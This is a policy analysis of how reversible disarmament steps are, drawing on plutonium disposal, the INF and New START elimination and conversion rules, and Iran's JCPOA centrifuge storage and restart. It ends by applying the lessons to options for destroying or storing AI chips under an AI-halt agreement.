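Plutonium disposal was less successful. In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of at least 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. Diluting plutonium with uranium does not prevent its reuse in weapons as well as diluting highly enriched uranium does, because chemists can separate the two elements. The two countries planned to turn the plutonium into reactor fuel instead. Irradiation changes the plutonium's mix of isotopes and leaves the remainder in intensely radioactive spent fuel, which is dangerous and expensive to reprocess.

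The American fuel plant in South Carolina ran billions of dollars over budget. By 2016 the US government wanted instead to mix the plutonium with inert material and bury it in a salt formation in New Mexico. Russia objected that this would leave the isotopes unchanged, so the Americans could dig the plutonium up and use it again. One could answer that recovering and purifying tonnes of buried plutonium would be slow, costly and conspicuous, which is all that the VERTIC definition requires. The two governments had not agreed on a test for choosing between these views.

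When Russia suspended the agreement in October 2016, its demands went beyond the technical dispute to include an end to American sanctions and a reduction of NATO forces in eastern Europe. The United States canceled its fuel plant in 2018, and Russia formally withdrew in October 2025. Neither country has disposed of its 34 tonnes.

### Does surviving knowledge defeat the principle?

Supporters of irreversibility concede that people can't unlearn how to make a bomb. VCDNP accepts that a state with enough time and resources could always restore its program if it were willing to endure the international reaction. The 2025 joint statement says that nothing is ever truly irreversible, but that a state can irreversibly eliminate the weapons themselves.

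They reply that a state needs more than knowledge. More than four fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced enriched uranium and plutonium. A state that has kept every design but has no fissile material still has to obtain some, and that work usually determines how long rearming takes. If it takes two years and is visible in satellite images, other states gain time and warning even though the designs survive.

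This reply works less well for a state with a large civil nuclear industry. Wilton Park (2023) notes that growing use of nuclear power will keep much of the necessary infrastructure in place, and that threat perceptions can change suddenly. A country with working enrichment plants and trained operators might need only months to produce material for a first weapon. Destroying its old military plants would not lengthen that time much, and limits or inspectors at the civil plants would help more.

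### Reversibility as insurance

Some governments see the ability to rearm as a reason to disarm, because they could recover if the other side cheated or a new threat appeared. In his 2024 remarks *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* (New Paradigms Forum), the former US arms control official Christopher Ford says irreversibility has acquired "all but totemic importance" among some supporters of disarmament. He pairs Isaiah's line about beating swords into plowshares with a lesser-known verse in which Joel calls for the reverse.

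In *The Abolition* (1984), the American writer Jonathan Schell proposed that nations abolish nuclear weapons but stay ready to rebuild them within weeks, so that a cheater would gain little. The economist Thomas Schelling objected in 2009 that many governments in such a world would be poised to rearm first in any crisis.

Which of them is right depends largely on the risk of a hidden arsenal. Suppose one of two disarmed states has secretly kept 20 warheads. Its rival is exposed until it can rebuild its own, so being ready to do that in 30 days rather than 500 makes it much safer. If neither side has hidden anything, that readiness only shortens the time for diplomacy. The case for keeping it as insurance therefore weakens as inspectors get better at finding hidden stocks, and a state has good reason to refuse permanent steps until they do.

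Insisting on permanence too early may also prevent an agreement. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited each side's deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 but did not require either side to destroy any, because the Bush administration wanted to keep a reserve in case conditions changed. Negotiators finished the treaty in about half a year, whereas START III, which would have included warhead destruction, was never completed. The comparison is weak evidence at best, since a dispute over missile defense also held up START III. The 2025 joint statement addresses this danger by not making a settled understanding of irreversibility a precondition for starting to disarm.

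The US position on nuclear testing shows why a state might keep the ability to reverse a commitment, and the risk of doing so. In 1995 Clinton supported a test ban on the conditions that the country maintain the ability to resume testing and that the president be prepared to withdraw if experts could no longer certify a weapon type critical to the deterrent. These conditions were meant to reassure the military and the weapons laboratories. The Senate still rejected the treaty in 1999, but the United States has conducted no explosive test since 1992, according to the public record up to the 2026 conference. Delegates there cited reports, which Rauf considers credible, that Washington might be considering a return to testing in Nevada. If it decides to resume, the readiness it maintained will allow it to test sooner.

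## How missiles and launchers were eliminated under the INF and New START treaties

Washington and Moscow have agreed on far more detailed procedures for eliminating missiles than for eliminating warheads. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of missiles, and the New START treaty of 2010 limited long-range missiles and bombers. Each has a protocol with detailed instructions, including where to cut a truck. The INF procedures worked largely as planned. Under New START, the United States altered some of its launchers instead of destroying them, and Russia never accepted that the altered launchers were out of use.

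### Destroying a missile under the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The best known were the Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads, and the two American missiles NATO deployed in response, the Pershing II and a ground-launched cruise missile. From June 1988, the two sides had 18 months to destroy the shorter-range missiles and three years to destroy the rest.

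A memorandum attached to the INF Treaty listed how many missiles and launchers each side had and where they were. Each side then checked the other through five kinds of inspection, which *On-Site Inspections INF Treaty* (2019) covers in separate chapters. Baseline inspectors compared the declared numbers with what they found at the sites. Elimination inspectors watched the destruction, closeout inspectors confirmed that a base had ended its missile work, and short-notice teams could return later. The fifth kind was continuous monitoring, in which American inspectors watched the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia from July 1988 and Soviet inspectors did the same at Magna, Utah.

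The instructions for destroying each type of missile are in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987). For an SS-20 and its launcher, the main steps were these:

1. Soviet technicians could remove the nuclear warhead devices and the guidance parts before the missile reached the elimination site.
2. An American inspector recorded the type and number of items, and could look inside the launch canister.
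3. Soviet crews blew up the missile in its canister or burned its stages. Before a burn, the inspector checked that the stage carried no measuring instruments, then watched it continuously until the burning ended.
4. The crews burned, crushed, flattened or blew up any remaining fuel, nozzles and motor cases. They also crushed or flattened the missile's front section.
5. They removed the mechanism that raised the missile from its launcher and cut each component into two roughly equal pieces, away from the assembly joints. They also cut at least 78 centimeters off the rear of the truck's chassis.
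6. A Soviet representative and the leader of the American team confirmed the result in writing.

Crews had to cut away from the joints because a mechanic could have bolted pieces separated at a joint back together. The ban on instruments kept the owner from collecting test data on the motor during the burn. American crews had to cut their launcher chassis in half, while Soviet crews had to cut off only the rear end of an SS-20 chassis, so the Soviet Union could keep the truck for other work.

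Each side could also launch up to 100 of its longer-range missiles in the first six months, and the Soviet Union disposed of 72 SS-20s this way. The launches had to be at least six hours apart, and every stage had to ignite. The owner could not collect flight data except for range safety, or use the missile as an interceptor target. Each side could disable and display 15 missiles, 15 canisters and 15 launchers. Each side had to demolish its fixed launch shelters and dig up or blow up the foundations. The broken foundations had to stay visible to satellites for six months or until an inspector had visited.

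The United States had eliminated 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846 by the deadline of June 1, 1991, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Together they eliminated 2,692 missiles over three years, or about five every two days.

The INF Treaty did not require either side to destroy any nuclear warheads. The United States rebuilt the Pershing II's warheads as bombs for aircraft. Both sides also kept similar missiles on ships and planes, as well as missile factories. A state that wanted its banned missiles back would have needed new rockets and launchers, but not new nuclear explosives.

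### What happened when the INF Treaty ended

The inspection rights expired in 2001, ten years after the last elimination. The United States later accused Russia of developing and deploying a banned ground-launched cruise missile. This was a new type, so the thorough destruction of the old missiles did not prevent it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), the United States gave notice of withdrawal on February 2, 2019, both sides suspended their participation, and the treaty lapsed on August 2.

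Sixteen days after that, the United States test-fired a cruise missile from a ground launcher at a range the treaty had banned. It could do this so soon because the missile was a version of the Tomahawk, which the navy had been allowed to keep. Fielding a working unit took longer, and the US Army first sent its new Typhon launcher, which fires Tomahawks, abroad in April 2024. That November, Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. Both countries had therefore kept enough related technology to rebuild this class of missiles within a few years, though the treaty had largely kept such missiles out of their arsenals for about 25 years.

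### Eliminating and converting under New START

New START took effect in February 2011. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, whether deployed or not. Silos, missile trucks, submarine launch tubes and bombers all counted as launchers. The 800 limit was meant to stop either side from expanding quickly with spare launchers.

The treaty left owners more choice than the INF Treaty had. The table draws on the US government's article-by-article analysis, *New START ABA*.

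| Item | What the owner had to do | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Solid-fuel missile | Blow up the first stage; or burn out its fuel and cut the case in two or make a one-meter hole in it; or wash out the fuel and crush, flatten or cut the case | If the case survived: usually 60 days in the open, with 30 days for inspection |
| Silo | Use a listed method or propose another | Visible during the work and for 60 days after; 30 days for inspection |
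| Missile truck | Carry out the complete set of prescribed steps | In the open for up to 60 days; 30 days for inspection |
| Bomber, eliminated | Cut off a wing or the tail, or cut the fuselage in two, away from assembly joints | In the open for 60 days |
| Bomber, converted | Make it incapable of using nuclear weapons | Grounded at a viewing site for 30 days |
| Submarine tube, converted | Make it incapable of launching a ballistic missile | Submarine open to inspection at its base for 30 days |

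The rules for solid-fuel missiles covered only the first stage, because a missile cannot take off without it. Inspectors no longer had to watch the destruction and could examine the remains afterward. They never visited some eliminations, because satellites were enough to confirm that a bomber had lost its wing. The owner gave notice when the work began and when it ended. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year across all forces, and the two exchanged about 2,000 notifications annually, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *New START Treaty*.

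The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) describes these rules as far less demanding than those of the first START treaty (1991). In *New START controversies* (2018), Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, attributes this partly to Russia's complaints about the cost of the old procedures.

Owners could also get some use out of the missiles they gave up. According to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), the United States removed six Minuteman III missiles and eight Trident II first stages from its count in 2024. It used up nine of these 14 in test launches or ground firings and eliminated the other five by the treaty's procedures.

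The rules for conversion were looser still. An owner could devise its own method, provided the other side could confirm the result. The owner had to hold an exhibition the first time it converted an item of a given type. If the other side doubted a new method, it could ask for a demonstration and raise the matter in the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission, but the owner could keep using the method in the meantime.

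### The dispute over converted launchers

In 2014, the United States had 886 launchers and needed to cut them to 800. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Plans Balanced Cuts to Nuclear Launchers Under Treaty With Russia* (2014) reported that the Pentagon would disable four of the 24 tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines. That removed 56 launchers, and converting 30 B-52H bombers to conventional weapons would remove the other 30. The United States also converted bombers that were no longer operational, and Russia later put the total number of converted bombers at 41.

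On the submarines, workers removed the gas generators that push a missile out of its tube, then bolted the tube covers shut. On the bombers, they removed an interconnection box and the switch that enables nuclear weapons. The War Zone's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* (2026) quotes Russia's description of the remaining changes, which included a plate to block the switch, caps on the loose wires and the removal of cable connectors. The tubes and the aircraft stayed in service.

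Russia complained about these methods before the deadline for the cuts, and the United States gave a demonstration. In 2017, the two governments considered a joint statement on their disagreement but did not issue one. When the deadline came in February 2018, Russia said publicly that it could not confirm the conversions. It later wrote to the US Congress to complain.

Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said in February 2019 that the converted launchers might carry 1,286 warheads "in the worst-case scenario" (quoted in MPR News, *Russian official*, 2019). He seems to have assumed nearly full loads, since eight warheads in each tube and 20 cruise missiles on each bomber come to 1,268. New START counted each bomber as one warhead whatever it carried, so the same launchers would have added only 489 warheads to the treaty count.

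The United States answered that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible. Russia could inspect the submarines for as long as the treaty lasted and see that the tubes were still disabled. Podvig at first thought that Russia probably had a point, because the treaty gave it the right to "confirm the results of the conversion", and a tube that could take a missile again looked more like an empty launcher than a converted one. Podvig suggested filling the tubes with concrete. But the protocol turned out to list several methods for converting submarine tubes, including removing the gas generator, and any one of them was sufficient. Podvig then called Russia's case weaker, though not baseless.

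Russia had a weaker complaint about four American training silos that the United States did not count as launchers. Podvig mostly agreed with the United States, because the silos were replicas that could not launch a missile. But the United States had counted them under the old START treaty, so he thought it should show Russia why they no longer qualified.

The two sides never settled the conversion dispute, though they extended the treaty in 2021. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. It also called off that November's meeting of the consultative commission, where it could have pressed its complaint. In February 2023, it suspended its participation in the treaty. The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* (2023) still listed the conversions among the issues that Russia could pursue if the parties returned to full implementation.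 They had not done so when the treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

The American answer depended on inspections, so it no longer held once they stopped. Before the treaty expired, the United States also began preparing to undo the conversions. In December 2024, Congress authorized but did not order the Air Force to restore the bombers' nuclear role after expiry. In July 2025, Congress provided $62 million to reopen the submarine tubes after March 1, 2026.

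These sums show roughly what reversal would cost. According to Defense News' *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (2024), the Air Force estimated that restoring nuclear capability to about 30 bombers would cost $4.5 million. That is about $150,000 per aircraft, though some members of Congress expected the work to cost much more. The submarine funding comes to about $1.1 million per tube, if it covers all 56. Neither figure would deter a government that had decided to expand its forces.

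### How fast the arsenals could grow

Since February 2026, no binding limit has applied to American or Russian long-range nuclear weapons. TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* reported that Putin offered to keep the old caps voluntarily for a year, but Trump turned him down. The United States had not reopened the closed missile tubes on its submarines by October, when Howard (2026), in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, counted 20 operational tubes on each.

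The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) estimates what each side could add.

| Step | Warheads it could add | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Load American bombers | Up to 800 | Days or weeks for the hundreds stored at bomber bases |
| Put more warheads on American submarine missiles | 400 to 500 realistically | Many months |
| Put more warheads on American land-based missiles and refill 50 empty silos | Up to 400 | Several years for the silos |
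| Reopen the 56 American tubes | About 220 to 280 at today's typical loads | Several months, perhaps years |
| Put more warheads on Russian land-based missiles | About 400 | Not estimated |
| Put more warheads on Russian submarine missiles | 200 to 300 | Not estimated |
| Load Russian bombers | Hundreds | Relatively quickly |

The figure for the reopened tubes is 56 multiplied by the four or five warheads that an American submarine missile now carries on average. This assumes that the navy has enough spare missiles to fill the tubes.

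If both countries expanded their deployed arsenals as much as they could, the arsenals might nearly double in size. The federation considers that very unlikely, partly because fully loaded missiles would leave commanders with fewer options. Most of the growth would come from stored warheads, which New START did not require either country to destroy. Restoring the disputed tubes would add less and take longer, and Podvig doubted in 2018 that they mattered much militarily.

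The number of missiles would grow more slowly than the number of warheads. American factories stopped building the Minuteman III in the 1970s, and its replacement, the Sentinel, is not yet in service, so a Minuteman is hard to replace regardless of how it was eliminated. The submarine fleet is also due to shrink. Howard notes that 12 new Columbia-class submarines with 16 tubes each will replace the 14 Ohio-class boats, which were built with 24 each. That will reduce the number of tubes from the original 336 to 192, and the reduction will last for decades because the hulls have no room for more. The Pentagon's choice of submarine will therefore limit launchers more firmly than the bolts and missing gas generators did.

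### Rules for an elimination procedure

Both treaties began with a count, and any later agreement should too, because inspectors cannot easily tell how large a stock was once it has been reduced to scrap. In 1990, it emerged that the Soviet declaration under the INF Treaty had left out SS-23 missiles, a banned type, held by East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. The Soviet government said it had transferred them before signing the treaty. A declaration should therefore cover items that a party has transferred to others, and inspectors need the right to keep searching after the last declared item has been eliminated.

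The next step is to choose a part whose loss disables the item. The part should be hard to replace, and inspectors should be able to recognize it without learning secrets. A missile's first stage meets both conditions fairly well, and because warheads and guidance parts were left out, neither side had to show the other its most sensitive technology. The gas generator was a poorer choice because the navy could install a new one. The procedure for AI chips should likewise destroy something the owner cannot simply reorder.

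Inspectors who watch items being destroyed, as they did under the INF Treaty, can follow each one from identification to destruction. This takes staff time and means admitting foreigners to a sensitive site. New START saved much of that effort by leaving the remains in the open where satellites could photograph them, which works well for a bomber with a wing removed. It would work less well for objects too small for satellites to identify, or for scrap that can't be traced to a particular item. In those cases, inspectors would have to watch the destruction or seal the remains until they could examine them.

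Conversion gives weaker protection than elimination because a converted launcher may be usable again within months if the treaty collapses and inspections stop. Negotiators who accept conversion should agree beforehand on what counts as a successful conversion and who decides if the two sides disagree. They could also set a separate, low limit on converted items and require each party to destroy the rest.

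## Stored centrifuges and a disabled reactor in Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran combined several kinds of disarmament step, and its collapse tested how hard each was to reverse. Iran put most of its surplus centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, into monitored storage. It shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and filled the core vessel of a reactor with concrete. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran took days to undo some of these steps and months to undo others, but it never got the reactor running.

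Iran negotiated the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union, and accepted limits in return for sanctions relief. The negotiators designed those limits around breakout time, here meaning the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. John Kerry, then US secretary of state, promised to lengthen it from "about two months" to "a minimum of a year", as quoted in FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015). Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) reports that the American team was told to keep it there for at least a decade.

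### How the limits added up to a year

According to JINSA (2022), a Washington think tank critical of the deal, breakout time depends on how much enriched uranium a state has, how highly enriched it is, how many centrifuges the state can use, and how efficient they are. The deal limited all four. The table gives the main figures, mostly from the deal's text (E3/EU+3 and Iran, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, 2015) and Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21*.

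| | Before the deal | Under the deal | Limit due to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges at Natanz | Over 16,000 installed, about 9,000 enriching | 5,060, all first-generation | January 2026 |
| Centrifuges at Fordow | About 2,700 installed | 1,044, none enriching uranium | January 2031 |
| Enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | January 2031 |
| Highest enrichment | 20% until early 2014, then 5% | 3.67% | January 2031 |
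| Advanced centrifuges | About 1,000 installed at Natanz, more in testing | Small tests only | Looser from 2024 |
| Breakout estimate | Two to three months | About a year | |

The official calculation used classified data, but a blog post by strategicsimplicity in *Coming Up Short* roughly reproduces it. A bomb takes about 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, and making that much takes about 1,000 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67%. The deal left Iran with 300 kg, so it would have to make another 700 kg. Its 5,060 centrifuges could produce about 90 kg a month, and in the model, Iran also installs 340 more each month. It would reach 1,000 kg after seven months. Enriching that to weapons grade would take just under two more months. Iran would also have to rearrange its centrifuges for the higher enrichment level, which brings the total closer to a year.

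The same arithmetic shows how much each limit contributed, though its results are lower than the official estimates because they leave out the time for rearranging the machines.

| Limits in force | Time to enrich enough for one bomb |
|---|---|
| Neither limit | 1 to 2 months |
| Limit on centrifuges only | 2 to 3 months |
| Limit on stock only | 5 to 6 months |
| Both limits | 8 to 9 months |

Removing the stock did more than removing the machines, because it forced Iran to repeat work it had already done. Before the deal, the Washington Institute estimated that Iran's 9,000 working centrifuges would need six to seven months if they started with natural uranium, but only three with the existing stock.

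The limit on enrichment level also lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, since uranium at 20% or 60% is much closer to weapons grade than the uranium Iran was allowed to produce. The research limits kept better centrifuges from shortening that time. Iran could test advanced centrifuges singly or in small groups, but could not keep the uranium they enriched.

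### What Iran stored and what it disabled

Iran took about 10,000 first-generation centrifuges and 1,000 of the more advanced IR-2m model out of service at Natanz, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. It moved them to Hall B of the same plant, along with pipes, valves and electrical equipment, and the IAEA monitored the hall continuously. Iran did not have to destroy the machines. It could take out a first-generation centrifuge only to replace one that inspectors had confirmed as failed, and it could make new ones only if the number of spares fell to 500.

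At Fordow, Iran left 1,044 centrifuges in place but removed all nuclear material. It disabled one set of centrifuges in the pilot plant at Natanz more thoroughly by removing the rotors and injecting epoxy resin into the pipes. It also sent 11 tonnes of enriched uranium material to Russia, according to World Nuclear News' *Implementation day for JCPOA*.

The most drastic measure applied to the unfinished reactor at Arak, which as originally designed could have produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. Iran removed the calandria, the vessel that holds the fuel channels, and filled its openings with concrete. On January 16, 2016, the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed that the vessel could not be used again in a nuclear installation. Iran kept the vessel and agreed to rebuild the reactor to a design that would make much less plutonium.

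In its February 2016 report on Iran, the IAEA estimated that checking the whole deal would cost only €9.2 million a year, including the wider inspections allowed under a separate protocol. It also found that every stored centrifuge was still in storage.

### Whether the year was real

Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, wanted Iran to destroy the spare centrifuges because he thought it "laughable" to suppose that a government racing for a bomb would leave them in storage. *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, a 2015 Brookings reply whose author had worked on an earlier US fact sheet about the talks, agreed that Iran would use the spares but said the official breakout estimate already included the time needed to reinstall them. Iran installed about 11,000 centrifuges between November 2011 and November 2013, or roughly 460 a month. At that pace, reinstalling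 13,000 would take more than two years, and inspectors would notice almost at once.

Brookings also argued that destroying the spares would backfire. Centrifuges break down, so Iran would have demanded a factory to make replacements. A legal factory would have made it harder for intelligence agencies to spot purchases and activity linked to a secret one.

Ali Akbar Salehi, then the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said in 2016 that Iran could restore its old capacity in 45 days. Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, found this plausible in the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*, because Iran still had the equipment and experienced staff. Meeting that deadline would have required installing about 240 centrifuges a day, about 16 times the rate from 2011 to 2013. Iran never tried to restore its capacity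 that quickly. Its fastest later rate, in 2025, was about 1,000 centrifuges a month.

Critics also questioned the other inputs. A bomb might need less than 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, and the centrifuges might perform better than in the past. Heinonen warned that if Iran let its stock grow by 100 kg a month, for instance by keeping the excess abroad under its own name, breakout time would fall to half a year within a few months. But the one-year estimate understated the time to a bomb because it left out the work of turning enriched uranium into a usable weapon. It also assumed that Iran would use its known plants. Defense One noted that a breakout using only secret sites would take much longer but would be harder for inspectors to detect.

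The deal's expiry dates were a more serious weakness than any of these inputs. Iran would begin building up advanced centrifuges after year ten under the enrichment plan it gave the IAEA, and according to Heinonen, breakout time would then shrink to a few weeks or less. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, was neutral on approving the deal. Albright (2015), in *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, told senators that the deal would make a weapons effort slow and easy to detect for ten years but leave the longer term in doubt.

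### How Iran restarted

President Trump withdrew from the deal on May 8, 2018, and restored US sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year. According to JINSA's *If Time Runs Out Again* (2019), Iran announced on May 8, 2019, that it would begin exceeding those limits and would take further steps every 60 days unless the remaining parties compensated it for the sanctions. Iran therefore set the pace of its restart partly as a bargaining tactic and could have moved faster. The IAEA confirmed the main steps.

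| Date | Step | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2019 | Stock passes 300 kg | About eight weeks from Iran's announcement |
| July 8, 2019 | Enrichment passes 3.67% | One day from the announcement |
| November 9, 2019 | Fordow enriches uranium again | Four days |
| February 2020 | Stock passes 1,000 kg | Under eight months from passing 300 kg |
| January 4, 2021 | Fordow enriches to 20% | Days from notice to the IAEA |
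| April 17, 2021 | Natanz enriches to 60% | Four days |
| April 21, 2021 | Six sets of IR-2m centrifuges, 1,044 machines, stand in the main plant at Natanz | About five months after the first set began work |

The steps that took days used centrifuges that were already installed. At Fordow, Iran only had to bring in uranium and start feeding it into the centrifuges. Reinstalling the IR-2m centrifuges took months. Iran installed about as many as it had put into storage, so most of them were presumably the stored ones.

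Rebuilding the enriched uranium stock also took months. The simple model predicts that 5,060 first-generation centrifuges would need seven or eight months to increase it from 300 kg to 1,000 kg. Iran took almost exactly that long, with some added output from Fordow and a few advanced centrifuges toward the end.

Antony Blinken, then the incoming US secretary of state, put breakout time at three to four months in January 2021. In February 2023, Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, put it at about 12 days. JINSA had warned that if breakout time fell below two months, the United States and its partners might be unable to detect a breakout and respond in time.

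Iran also reduced monitoring. In February 2021, it stopped applying the deal's special inspection measures, and the IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. In June 2022, Iran removed the remaining cameras that the agency had installed under the deal. Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants, but they could no longer tell how many centrifuges Iran might have elsewhere.

### What became of Arak

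In January 2019, Salehi told Iranian television that Iran had secretly bought replacements for the reactor's tubes before filling the originals. MEMRI's *Iran's Nuclear Chief Salehi* (2019) summarizes the interview. Salehi was answering hard-liners who accused the government of destroying the reactor. "We even made new bridges so that we could quickly revert", he said, in the translation published by Radio Farda.

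Salehi had a political reason to downplay the damage, and a set of tubes is not a complete reactor vessel. The purchase still exposed a gap in the deal. Inspectors could count every centrifuge rotor tube, which Iran would need to build new centrifuges, but Iran did not have to declare spare parts for the Arak reactor.

Iran slowly continued work on the modernized reactor instead of returning to the original design. NIAC's *Iran Unfiltered* reported that Salehi complained in the same month that China had slowed its help. The reactor was still unfinished, with no nuclear material inside, when Israel bombed it on June 19, 2025.

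The concrete therefore outlasted every limit on enrichment, but it may not be the only reason the reactor stayed disabled. Iran could have made a bomb much faster from uranium, using plants that already worked. It had little reason to spend years restoring a reactor whose plutonium would then have to be separated in another plant. Nobody learned how quickly Iran could have repaired Arak if it had made that its priority.

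### Experience as the lasting loss

The Washington Institute warned before the deal that research on better centrifuges was perhaps the most important threat to the one-year margin. After 2019, Iran went well beyond research by building thousands of advanced machines and learning to install and run them in large numbers.

The strategicsimplicity post estimates how much this experience shortens Iran's breakout time. By 2025, Iran was installing about six sets of centrifuges a month instead of the two assumed for 2015, and each new machine did about six times as much work. At that pace, the deal's old limits on enriched uranium and centrifuges would give a breakout time of four to five months instead of a year. Even if Iran gave up all its enriched uranium and dismantled every centrifuge, breakout would take only six or seven months, so limits of this kind could no longer restore the one-year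 breakout time.

That estimate assumes Iran already has enough centrifuges to install them that quickly. In 2025, it may have been drawing on centrifuges made earlier, and attacks have since damaged its factories. If Iran had to make each centrifuge first, breakout could take considerably longer. The post therefore suggests that a new deal could require Iran to destroy its spare centrifuges and let inspectors monitor centrifuge production again.

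Some of this learning would have happened under the deal. Institute for Science and International Security (2016) described Iran's plan to expand the manufacture of its two most advanced centrifuge models after year eight and to build up other advanced types in years 11 to 13. The deal's collapse meant that Iran learned sooner, and without the limits on its enriched uranium stock and enrichment level that would have applied until 2031.

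### What inspectors can account for in December 2026

Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). A second war began on February 28, 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities. The two sides agreed on a ceasefire in June, and Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said inspections of the enrichment sites were "going to happen" (Euronews, *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'*, 2026). The ceasefire later collapsed, according to JINSA's *The Long, Dark Shadow of the Iran Nuclear Deal*.

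By late November, inspectors had still not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. In the previous quarter, they had inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% was 440.9 kg as of June 13, 2025, the day the bombing began. By the agency's usual measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency cannot establish how much is left, in what form, or where.

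The agency also doesn't know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on June 12, 2025, but the bombing prevented inspectors from visiting the next day as planned. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that the agency cannot tell whether the plant contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex. Grossi said in March that much of the 60% uranium was probably stored in that complex.

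If the uranium is intact and Iran can reach it, the loss of the large plants matters less, because enriching a bomb's worth from 60% to weapons grade takes about a twentieth of the work needed from 3.67%. A single set of about 170 advanced centrifuges could do it in roughly three weeks. The stock is hidden, and its location can't be determined from the bombing or the earlier inspections.

In 2016, Iran's centrifuges were intact, but inspectors knew where all the declared ones were and could visit them daily. The strikes destroyed far more equipment than the deal did, but they also ended most of the inspections that would reveal an attempt to rebuild.

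### What storage cost and what the collapse cost

Storage would have mattered most if Iran had raced for a bomb while its uranium stock was still at 300 kg. The simple model can compare that race under different assumptions about the stored machines. It again leaves out the time needed to rearrange them, and it assumes that Iran could not make new centrifuges in the meantime.

| Stored centrifuges | Time to enrich enough for one bomb |
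|---|---|
| Destroyed in 2016 | About 10 months |
| First-generation machines reinstalled at 340 a month | 8 to 9 months |
| IR-2m machines reinstalled over five months, as in 2020 and 2021 | About 7 months |
| All reinstalled within Salehi's 45 days | About 3 months |

Storing the centrifuges instead of destroying them would have shortened breakout time by one to three months at the speeds Iran actually achieved, and by about seven months at Salehi's speed. This gap is a good reason to measure how quickly a party can reinstall its equipment before agreeing to let the equipment be stored.

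However, Iran let its uranium stock grow rather than racing. By February 2020, it had enough low-enriched uranium for a bomb. The limit on stock had stopped working, and breakout time in the model had fallen to roughly two to three months, without any large-scale return of stored centrifuges. Destroying all the stored centrifuges in 2016 would not have prevented this, because Iran could produce the uranium with the 5,060 centrifuges it was allowed to run. Nor would it have prevented enrichment to 20% and 60%, which Iran began with equipment it had kept in place or was allowed to test. Most of the lost time therefore resulted from the political collapse.

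It is debatable how much of that collapse to blame on the American withdrawal. JINSA objects that the deal's supporters compare events since 2018 with an imaginary history in which the deal solved the problem. The limit on the number of centrifuges would have expired in January 2026 in any case. But Iran kept to the main limits for a year after the United States left, and the deal's 300 kg stockpile limit and 3.67% enrichment limit would still have applied today.

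Storing the 1,000 IR-2m machines looks like the hardest choice to defend. Heinonen's figures imply that each did four to five times the work of a first-generation machine, so together they could roughly match all 5,060 centrifuges that Iran was allowed to run. The argument about spares did not apply to them, since no IR-2m was enriching uranium under the deal. If Iran had agreed, it could have kept its old machines as spares and destroyed the advanced ones.

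## Destroying AI chips instead of storing them

An agreement to halt frontier AI must specify what happens to existing AI chips. Their owners could keep using them under inspection, put them in monitored storage, disable them or destroy them. The restart times in the table are rough judgments.

| Option | Steps | Restart time | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored use | Declare the site, admit inspectors, slow the network so that chips can run models but not train them | Hours or days, longer if the owner must rewire | Inspection for as long as the agreement lasts | Training disguised as permitted work; expelled inspectors |
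| Monitored storage | Count the chips, take them out of their servers, seal and watch them | Weeks | Lost services, guarded warehouses | Swapped chips; seals broken after a withdrawal |
| Disablement | Remove or damage a part and keep the rest | Weeks to months | Lost services, replacement parts | Hidden spares; skilled repair |
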